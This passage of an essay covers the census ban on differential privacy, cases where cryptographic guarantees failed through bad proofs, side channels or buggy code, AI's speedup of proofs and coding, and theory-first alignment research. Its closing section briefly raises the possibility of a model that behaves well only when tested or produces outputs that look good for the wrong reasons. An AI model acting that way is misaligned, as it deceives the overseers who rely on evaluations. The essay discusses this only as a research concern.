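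The official reason for the ban is accuracy. The Census Bureau said noise had led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not answer when asked for examples. At the August conference, officials added that noise is hard to explain to users and that balancing detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a policy question. Jarosz and colleagues reply that although preferring accuracy is a policy choice, selecting the method is a technical one. They also report that the officials offered anecdotes but no research.

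Coarsening is not reliably more accurate than adding noise. Rounding to the nearest 10 produces a typical error of about 2.9, almost the same as Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Rounding has the advantage that its error never exceeds 5, but the errors can all be in the same direction. If 100 villages each have three cases of a disease, every count rounds to zero and so does their sum. With the noise, the sum would be 300, give or take about 28. Adding a random number is also easy to explain, and users can allow for it in their calculations.

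Nor does coarsening reliably protect anyone. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, an open letter that many other theorists signed, imagines a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two businesses:

| Total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Beer businesses in North Bend | 17 |
| Beer businesses in South Bend | 16 |
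| Breweries in the county | 19 |
| Bottlers in the county | 14 |
| Publicly owned: North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler | 21 |

Adding the totals for South Bend and for publicly owned businesses, then subtracting the total for breweries, gives 16 + 21 − 19 = 18. This counts South Bend's bottler twice and no other business, so the bottler has 9 employees. The other three figures follow. The Bureau could prevent this by rounding the totals or withholding one, but it would have to check every combination of statistics it publishes, and Dinur and Nissim's theorem also applies to rounded answers.

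Dwork also alleges a political motive. The letter cites the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship, even if the census asked about it. The law requires the Bureau to conceal individual answers with or without differential privacy. The complaint shows why some supporters wanted the ban, but it doesn't prove why the department issued it. Some opponents of the 2020 system dislike the ban too, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a briefing from APDU, an association of data users.

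### Delayed surveys and the 2030 census

The effects appeared first in the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households every year about topics such as income, housing and health insurance. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the 2025 results indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested to the Commerce Secretary in September. The Bureau released the main one-year tables on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual.

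CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of those tables with tables from the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of lost detail. This is somewhat reassuring, but the main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, which are the easiest to protect. Smaller places depend on figures that combine five years of answers. According to Census State Data Centers (2026), neither those figures nor the anonymised individual records that researchers use had a release date as of mid-October. The five-year figures will change gradually, because the next set includes four years of data with the old protections. The first set entirely without added noise will cover 2025 to 2029.

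The 2030 census faces a larger change because the Bureau had planned it around differential privacy. The Bureau now intends to publish trial data in mid-2027. Officials pointed out in August that the last redistricting data without noise, from 1980, had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd expects coarsening to reduce the detail drastically, and he told NPR he was "pretty sure" most political mapmakers would find the results unusable.

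The administration has also proposed dropping the census questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation and leaving many noncitizens out of the count (Law360, *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*). Leaked planning documents cite the ban on noise as a reason for dropping the questions, according to Jarosz and colleagues. The proposal had drawn nearly 150,000 comments by mid-November (The Census Project, *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors*, 2026). A future administration could revoke the order before 2030, but the Bureau would have lost years of preparation.

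### Deployment can be reversed

A study of lags that ended in August 2021, when the redistricting data came out, would have counted differential privacy as a success 15 years after its definition. The ban followed less than five years later. SIKE fell out of use because mathematicians broke it, and elliptic curves are being phased out because quantum computers threaten them, but the census ban came while differential privacy's theorem was still sound. A record of lags should therefore also include how long each guarantee stayed in use.

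Central control made both the adoption and the ban quick. The Bureau could protect 331 million people without persuading any of them, just as browser makers could switch on post-quantum key exchange for everyone. But one official could then remove the protection with a signature. No single person could abolish HTTPS, because thousands of companies and millions of site owners would have to stop using it.

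The benefits of differential privacy were also harder to see than its drawbacks. Mapmakers noticed a block with children and no adults, but any attack it prevented would have gone unnoticed. OnTheMap, the oldest deployment, may outlast the census system for a while. It belongs to a family of products that use state employment records, and the Bureau will keep adding noise to those products where its agreements with states require it, until it renegotiates those agreements.

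| Milestone | Differential privacy |
|---|---|
| Problem stated | 1977, Dalenius's goal; 2006, the present definition |
| Theorem proved | 2003, that too many accurate answers reveal a database; 2006, that Laplace noise meets the definition |
| Efficient construction | 2006 for simple counts; about 2020 for a whole census |
| Standard published | None that fixes one version; NIST's guidelines on evaluation, 2025 |
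| First product | 2008, OnTheMap |
| Majority use | Not reached for official statistics in general; the US census used it for the 2020 results, and the Department of Commerce banned it in 2026 |

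## Do deployed systems deliver what the theorems promise?

The ban on differential privacy in the census was public and took effect on a known date. Other guarantees fail while people still rely on them, and years can pass before anyone notices.

| What was at fault | Case | Went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The proof | OCB2 encryption | 2004 to 2018 |
| The model | RSA keys leaking through timing | 1977 to 1996 |
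| The code | Heartbleed | 2012 to 2014 |
| The computer's arithmetic | Noise in differential privacy | 2006 to 2012 |

The first counterfeiting flaw in Zcash resembles the OCB2 case because Zcash's designers relied on an incomplete security argument. A theorem can also hold exactly but guarantee very little, as with the census's ε of 19.61.

### A wrong proof: OCB2

OCB2 encrypts a message and adds a tag, a checksum that only someone with the key can compute, so that the receiver can tell if the message has been altered. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security reduction, a proof meant to show that breaking OCB2 would mean breaking the cipher inside it, normally AES (Minematsu 2018, *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*). ISO made OCB2 a standard in 2009.

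OCB2 cuts a message into 16-byte blocks and gives each position a secret mask, Δ. The sender encrypts most blocks as Δ ⊕ AES(Δ ⊕ block), where ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. For the last block, the sender computes AES(Δ ⊕ length), without the outer Δ, and uses the result to hide the block. The proof requires that the two formulas never be applied to the same input with the same mask, because their results would then differ by exactly Δ. Rogaway stated this rule in his paper, but OCB2 does not always follow it.

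Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, show how to exploit this:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message, M₁ and M₂, where M₁ is the code for "this block is full" (fifteen zero bytes, then the number 128). The encrypted blocks are C₁ and C₂.
2. The attacker sends the receiver a single block, C₁ ⊕ M₁, with the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂.
3. The receiver treats position 1 as the last block and applies the second formula where the sender applied the first. The masks cancel, and the tag is correct every time.

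Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found the flaw in OCB2 while rereading its proof for educational purposes. It looked tiny, and at first they tried to repair it. Less than three weeks after they published their attack, other researchers had extended it to decrypt messages. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". In January 2019, the committee responsible for the standard announced that nobody should use OCB2 any more (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2019).

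One extra XOR per message would have prevented the attack. The 2011 version, OCB3, does not have this flaw, but *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* reports a smaller gap in its proof. The gap matters when the nonce, a number that must be different for each message, is short.

### A channel the model left out

Security models for RSA traditionally let the attacker see messages but not measure how long decryption takes. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that these times can reveal the private key.

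To raise a number to a secret exponent, a computer works through the exponent's binary digits. For each digit, it squares the running result and, if the digit is 1, also multiplies by the original number. Some multiplications take slightly longer than others. An attacker who knows the first few digits can calculate which messages would make the next multiplication slow. If those messages take longer on average, the next digit is 1. The attacker then moves on to the following digit.

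In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh used a related attack to recover a web server's RSA key over a local network. The server ran OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that already included a defence called blinding but left it off by default. Bob's toy RSA key, with modulus 33 and secret exponent 7, shows how blinding works. To decrypt 31, Bob picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 31 by 2³, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. He raises 17 to the power 7, gets 8, and halves it to recover the message, 4. The attacker doesn't know Bob's random number, so can't predict which multiplications will be slow. OpenSSL's developers switched blinding on by default after the attack, seven years after Kocher's paper.

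### Heartbleed

TLS has an optional feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it some data and asking for the data back. The request includes the data's length. In March 2012, OpenSSL released code that did not check that this length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive that byte followed by about 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

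Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the bug independently, and it became public in April 2014 as Heartbleed. About half a million web servers were vulnerable, roughly 17% of those using encryption. The fix added a check on the length, and no theorem about RSA or TLS was wrong.

Programming mistakes cause failures much more often than wrong proofs do. David Lazar and colleagues at MIT examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities reported between 2011 and 2014. They traced 83% to applications that misused an encryption library and 17% to the libraries themselves.

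### Noise with gaps in it

The proof that Laplace noise protects privacy assumes that the noise can take any value. If a faulty program adds only even numbers and an agency publishes a count of 43, the true count must be odd. An attacker who has narrowed the count to 39 or 40 then knows it is 39, however large the noise is.

Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found a subtler version of this fault in all four general-purpose systems then publicly available. Computers store decimal numbers to about 16 significant digits. The usual method of generating Laplace noise takes the logarithm of a random number and rounds the result, which makes some values impossible. Which outputs are impossible therefore depends on the true count to which the noise is added. In one of Mironov's examples, ε is 1/3 and the true count is either 0 or 1. An output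 of 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² can only come from a count of 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² can only come from a count of 0. Either output would reveal the true count, although under the theorem no output can change the odds by more than a factor of 1.4.

Mironov proposed rounding the published answer to a coarser grid, and proved that this works under mild assumptions about the computer's arithmetic. Adoption was slow, and eleven years later Desfontaines (2023) listed one library whose maintainers had fixed such flaws, one with only a partial defence and one abandoned without a fix. Another remedy is whole-number noise, which the Census Bureau used in 2020. But in *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) found that some programs take longer to generate larger whole numbers, so someone who times them can estimate the noise and subtract it.

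### Two attacks on lattice assumptions

A new attack on a hardness assumption can weaken a guarantee even when the proof, model and code are sound. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the kind of repeating pattern used to keep Kyber's keys short.

The algorithm solves certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of learning with errors. For a fixed number of structured blocks of size n, its running time grows roughly like n^(c log₂ n) for some constant c. With c = 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Cryptographers had expected the running time to grow exponentially, so that doubling n would roughly square the number of steps.

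The real c is much larger than 1. The expert panel CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM or of the signature standard ML-DSA. If the formula held exactly, c would be above 15. Older attacks need far less computation and are still impractical. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks instead of enlarging them, so the new attack's advantage does not grow with the security level.

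CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make it easier to carry out at the sizes people use. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and standardising more schemes with different foundations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warns that people who rush to replace keys could make mistakes more dangerous than the attack. On 3 December, NIST was still confident in its standards but said it was urgent to re-evaluate the field's projections in light of AI's progress.

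In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) finds the result reassuring because it suggests that AI companies have searched for attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found nothing better. That inference would be stronger if the companies reported their failed attempts, as CIRG has asked.

An earlier claim would have been much more serious if correct. In August 2026, Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for a problem that Oded Regev had linked to lattices in 2004, in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026). It would also have applied to lattices without special structure, including those behind FrodoKEM, the cautious alternative to Kyber. Experts took the claim seriously because Simon's 1994 quantum algorithm had inspired the one that threatens RSA. They found gaps in the proof within a week, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time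 Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026).

The gaps in the proof left open whether the algorithm worked. On 15 August, 12 days after Simon submitted the paper, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) published a proof that it cannot, *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*. The algorithm receives many samples, each a random n-bit number paired with a quantum state that carries a little information about the secret. After an early step, it uses only about the top third of each number's bits. In an expanded version, *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms* (2026), they show that this hides the answer almost completely. With 300-bit numbers and a million samples, the algorithm's advantage over guessing the secret's last bit is about 2⁻⁸⁰. They checked the argument in Lean.

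The error in OCB2's proof went unnoticed for 14 years, while Simon's algorithm stood for 12 days. This is probably because more experts examined Simon's claim, which threatened standards that the whole field was adopting. Few people had a reason to reread OCB2's accepted proof.

### Do security proofs mislead?

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that the term "provable security" overstates what the proofs establish. One of their complaints is that a reduction may turn a fast attack on a scheme into only a much slower attack on the underlying problem. In a common method of signing with RSA, the signer hashes the message to a number about as large as the modulus, then applies the secret exponent. The original reduction turns a forger who tries 2⁶⁰ hashes into an algorithm that solves the RSA problem only once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, so if the forger needs 2⁸⁰ steps, the algorithm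 needs about 2¹⁴⁰. Breaking a 1,024-bit key takes only about 2⁸⁰ steps anyway, so the theorem does not rule out such a forger. Ruling one out would require a key of well over 3,072 bits, but engineers rarely choose key lengths based on the reduction.

Koblitz and Menezes also argue that proofs can encourage people to remove useful precautions. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a key exchange protocol that omitted a check on incoming keys because the proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and attacks on versions without the check. He had a stake in the dispute, since he had helped design MQV, which HMQV was meant to improve.

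Defenders, including Katz and Lindell, reply that a proof narrows down where to look for faults. If a scheme with a correct proof fails, the cause must be a false assumption, something outside the model, or the implementation. Without a proof, the basic design could also be at fault.

The history of RSA padding supports those who defend proofs. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the security argument for Bellare and Rogaway's 1994 method, but other researchers soon proved that the method is secure with RSA in the random oracle model. Bleichenbacher had already found a practical attack on the format that had no proof. OCB2 is evidence for both sides. Its proof gave people false confidence for 14 years, but Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw by reading that proof, which also showed them how to repair the scheme. Proofs seem to make failures rarer and easier to locate, but a proof that few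 people have checked deserves much less confidence than the word "proof" suggests.

### Why error-correcting codes mostly escape these problems

Testing OCB2 on random messages would not have exposed its flaw, because a random first block matches the dangerous one only once in 2¹²⁸ tries. But an attacker can choose that block. In radio communication, an error-correcting code's rare failure cases stay rare because noise does not adapt to the code.

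Engineers can also measure how often a code fails. If they send a million blocks and 100 fail, the failure rate is about one in 10,000, give or take 10%. This measurement is valid even if the theory behind the code is wrong or missing, which is why 5G can use a polar decoder that Arıkan's theorem does not cover. Measurement continues during use, when a phone reports the blocks it could not decode, and the network resends them and lowers the data rate if too many fail. Encryption has no similar measurement, because a million failed attacks are little evidence that the next one will fail.

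Codes have some of the same problems. A jammer can adapt to the code, and very low error rates are hard to check. At ten gigabits per second, a link with one error in 10¹⁵ bits produces an error about once every 28 hours, so engineers can miss an error floor in simulations.

### Code with machine-checked proofs

Programmers can prevent many of these failures by proving properties of the code itself. The developers of HACL\*, a library from Microsoft, the French research institute Inria and others, do this in a language called F\*. A programmer writes a short mathematical specification and a fast program, and software checks that the two agree on every possible input. It also checks that the program never reads memory it shouldn't, which was the fault in Heartbleed. To prevent timing leaks, F\* gives secret numbers a type that the program cannot compare or divide. Researchers verifying Kyber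 with similar methods discovered one of its timing leaks, a division that involved a secret number. After the checks, the tools translate the F\* program into ordinary C.

Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, generates the arithmetic code for elliptic curves together with a proof that it is correct. One popular curve uses remainders after division by 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These remainders are too long for a processor to handle at once, so programs typically split them into five pieces and carry digits between them. The proof covers every input, so it rules out even carrying mistakes that affect too few inputs for random tests to find.

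Firefox began using HACL\* in November 2017, within weeks of the conference paper describing it, and Chrome adopted code from Fiat-Crypto in 2018. Verified code also runs in the Linux kernel. Python adopted verified code in 2023, after a researcher found a memory bug in the hash function code it had been using.

The last step was quick because the new code did the same job as the old at similar speed, so no standard had to change and users did not have to do anything. The earlier steps took much longer. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to prove programs correct in the late 1960s, but writing such proofs by hand was too laborious for fast cryptographic code. Automatic provers became good enough to do much of the work only in the 2000s. Even with their help, the first version of HACL\* took about 23,000 lines of F\* to produce 7,000 lines of C.

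These proofs also rely on models. The proofs usually cover the C program, but an ordinary compiler can turn C that runs in constant time into machine code that doesn't. HACL\* and Fiat-Crypto mainly cover ciphers, hash functions and arithmetic. Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL's message-handling code, so using either library inside OpenSSL would not have prevented it.

| Milestone | Verified cryptographic code |
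|---|---|
| Problem stated | 1967–69, Floyd and Hoare, for programs in general |
| Theorem proved | 2014, for the core of one fast elliptic-curve program |
| Efficient construction | 2017, HACL\* |
| Standard published | None |
| First product | 2017, Firefox, among major browsers |
| Majority use | Probably about 2018 for elliptic-curve arithmetic in browsers, through Chrome; not reached for whole encryption libraries |

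## Can AI shorten the path from theorem to deployment?

In November 2026 a mathematician released a machine-checked proof more than 700 times as long as the F\* code behind the first version of HACL\*. He had found it with an AI system, and volunteers confirmed it within a day. By then AI had clearly sped up proving theorems and writing code. It had done much less to speed up work on definitions, standards and replacing equipment, which caused most of the delay for several of the older guarantees.

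### Proofs and their checking

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper.

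Lean's users certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The theorem at the end of the code is Mathlib's statement. Two separate tools compared them.
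- Every step is valid. Several independently written checkers agreed, including two that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

Three other results from the autumn of 2026 give measured times, though for different tasks.

| Result | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Release to certification | 1 day |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Writing a machine-checked version of a known result | 11 days |
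| Classification of finite simple groups | Writing a machine-checked version of a known result | 24 days |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory | Release to acceptance by outside experts | A few weeks |

Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the Fermat proof, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Agents have also formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to some 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math describes how its agents converted this proof into Lean and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Georges Gonthier and colleagues had earlier spent six years, until 2012, formalizing one part of the classification, whose original proof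 was 255 pages long.

The Yang–Mills result concerns the theory behind the strong nuclear force. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that a pure version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a prize problem. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November but complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. Their review probably took longer than the Riemann check because the experts had to judge whether the formal statement captured what physicists mean by the theory.

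noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. Mathematicians agreed long ago on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, but a new security definition has no such history of agreement. Lean would accept correct proofs about the students' bad definitions of secrecy just as it would accept correct proofs about a good one.

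Explaining a proof also takes longer than checking it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein began a readable guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later, a version of the Lean proof appeared that was 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so the gap between checking and explanation may close quickly too. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), as of 25 November the proof still lacked a full exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for proving the hypothesis.

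Theoretical computer science, which supplies most of the theorems behind encryption, had been slow to adopt Lean. In September the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested that formal proofs in the field are probably many times longer than human-written ones. A month later OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a Lean proof, so length was already less of an obstacle.

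### Code

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

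The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Some workplace tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap, but probably not by that much. At OpenAI, agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for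 the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Anthropic reports the largest effect on coding. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic's overall progress has sped up far less. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully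 check the estimate. If it is roughly right, the gap between the growth in code and the speedup in progress suggests that something other than coding now limits how fast the models improve, though lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found even less, with "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). The October report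 deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, though the situation may have changed since.

The most valuable coding work for a new guarantee is often reducing overhead. AI is well suited to this when a computer can time each attempt and test the results. In an 11-hour overnight run, Gemini 4 Argon searched a Google codebase of about 205,000 lines and cut one delay in long sessions by about 40%. Engineers shipped two of its optimisations and rejected four (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026, *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*).

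Each large gain in homomorphic encryption came from a new method, not from tuning. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that paper's improvement. The test covered only one technique in one field, and the autumn's proofs show that AI can have new ideas in mathematics.

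### Definitions, standards and equipment

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of this progress, rewards a model for correct answers, so it works best when a computer can recognise them. Nobody has an automatic test for a good definition. The closest evidence comes from METR, which asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that also requires deciding what should count as success. METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). AI could still help by looking for flaws in definitions that people propose.

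Standards take time partly because rival companies and governments have to agree. In 3GPP, coalitions and patents mattered as well as simulations, and faster simulations would not have changed the date of the next mobile generation. NIST's competition also gave people years to try to break the candidates. AI is speeding up those attacks, as the withdrawal of HAWK showed, but NIST still expected its current signature round to last about two years.

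Equipment changes even more slowly. A company that finishes its new software in a week instead of a year still has to wait for factories, budgets and maintenance schedules.

People also need to understand what they are deploying. But the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions and required a video of an author explaining each one (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). The public list still grew to 1,665 papers, about twice the number at each of the two previous conferences.

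The rules concern theorists, so they are only indirect evidence about products. But engineers who use a theorem without understanding it can easily violate its conditions, as the hashing mistakes in six zero-knowledge systems showed.

### What would remain of a 20-year lag?

Suppose a guarantee takes 20 years to get from theorem to majority use, and research and coding account for 40% of that, or 8 years. If AI makes that work ten times faster, it takes 0.8 years. The other 12 years stay the same, so the lag falls to 12.8 years.

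In general, if a share f of a lag L becomes s times faster, the new lag is

L × (1 − f + f/s).

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. For a 20-year lag, it gives these results in years:

| Share that speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 16.4 | 16 |
| 40% | 16 | 12.8 | 12 |
| 80% | 12 | 5.6 | 4 |

The tenfold speedup is an assumption. METR's estimate for Anthropic is closer to twofold, while converting known proofs into Lean has become much more than ten times faster. Gains beyond tenfold hardly matter, because if research takes 40% of the total time, even instant research would save only another 0.8 years.

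The share matters much more, and it has varied widely. Counting the years before an efficient construction existed gives a rough estimate of it.

| Case | Lag | Before an efficient construction | Lag if that part were ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption, 1976 to majority use in 2017 | 41 years | 1 year | 40.1 years |
| Polar codes, 2008 to the 5G standard in 2018 | 10 years | 3 years, to the list decoder | 7.3 years |
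| Learning with errors, 2005 to majority use in about 2025 | 20 years | 12 years, to Kyber | 9.2 years |
| Short zero-knowledge proofs, 1985 to Zcash in 2016 | 31 years | 28 years, to Pinocchio | 5.8 years |

These figures are crude. Few people worked on lattices while quantum computers seemed remote, so not all of the early years were research time. Some of the later years went into coding, which AI could shorten. The formula also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. In practice steps overlap, as when Chrome shipped Kyber before NIST had finished the standard, and speeding up one step saves no time if another step running alongside it finishes later.

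### Could AI shorten the human steps too?

The calculation keeps the 12 human years fixed, which may be too pessimistic. People often wait because they have no better way to gain confidence, and machine-checked proofs can replace some of that waiting. For example, a full Lean version of OCB2's proof would have exposed the flaw in 2004 instead of 2018. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says mathematicians like that they can work "even with people that they never met before". An engineer could likewise rely on a stranger's proof, provided somebody has checked the definition.

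AI could also revive neglected ideas. An AI agent could test hundreds of old proposals in the kind of large simulation that LDPC codes lacked in the 1980s, with little risk to anyone's career.

Standards bodies might replace part of a long public trial with an intensive AI search for attacks. But a failed search only rules out attacks that the model used could find. If models keep improving at the rate METR has measured, next year's models may break a scheme that this year's could not. Committees could reasonably respond by waiting longer, or by requiring larger safety margins and a backup scheme.

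Fear of AI-found attacks can also speed up adoption, as it did when Cloudflare brought forward its deadline for post-quantum encryption. AI agents could help other organisations follow by finding and rewriting old cryptography in their software, though nobody has yet published a good measurement of how much time this saves.

If AI halved the 12 human years as well, the lag in the example would fall from 12.8 years to 6.8. Such a halving seems plausible for a guarantee that reaches users through a browser update, but unlikely for one that needs new chips or an agreement between governments.

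## Do these histories predict anything about theory-first alignment?

Even if AI cut a 20-year lag to 6.8 years, a guarantee proved in December 2026 would not reach majority use until 2033. Theory-first alignment researchers are still looking for such a guarantee. The more closely their work resembles coding theory or cryptography, the more useful the older cases are for judging their prospects.

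### What ARC would have to build

ARC's researchers hope to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. A researcher at ARC lists what this requires:

1. Estimators that predict a model's average behaviour from its weights, without relying on sample runs.
2. Tools that detect structure as training adds it to the weights, and use it to improve the estimators.
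3. A way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot.
4. A mathematical function that scores how good the model's outputs are.
5. Optionally, a way to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons.

A question about whole numbers illustrates the first item. Give a number the score +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose you want the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and a random check of 1,000 finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Ordinary sampling uses the average of the checked scores as the estimate, which is 40/1,000, or 0.04. An ARC-style estimator treats the unchecked scores as canceling out, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the second estimate is roughly a thousand times closer.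 The newly proved Riemann hypothesis implies that over long ranges the average shrinks almost as fast as it would for coin tosses.

The second method does not depend on unseen cases resembling those already seen. This matters for a model that might behave well only when tested.

ARC's best estimator works on simple neural networks with random weights and random inputs, where it needs less computation than sampling. The second item is necessary because training makes weights far from random. The researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind. ARC has spent very little time on the third and fourth items, and nobody has turned the fifth into a precise conjecture.

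### Kosoy's theory of agents

Vanessa Kosoy is working on a mathematical theory of agents, systems that learn about the world and plan to achieve goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so one of Kosoy's aims is to find a version that one could.

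Another is to prove that an agent will learn to do well in whatever world it is in. No such guarantee can cover every world. If one of two buttons permanently destroys a machine, the machine cannot test which is safe without risking destruction. Learning time also cannot depend only on how much there is to learn, because a 40-bit password holds little information but takes about 550 billion guesses on average to find. A useful theorem needs assumptions that exclude such worlds without excluding the real one.

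Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* describes three ways the theory could reach real systems. Researchers might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, the method behind current AI. They might design new learning algorithms that come with proofs. Or they might prove that a simple algorithm is safe and build a practical one that resembles it. 5G's polar decoder is a precedent for the third route, since it resembles the decoder in Arıkan's theorem. Engineers didn't need a proof for the 5G decoder because they could measure how often it failed.

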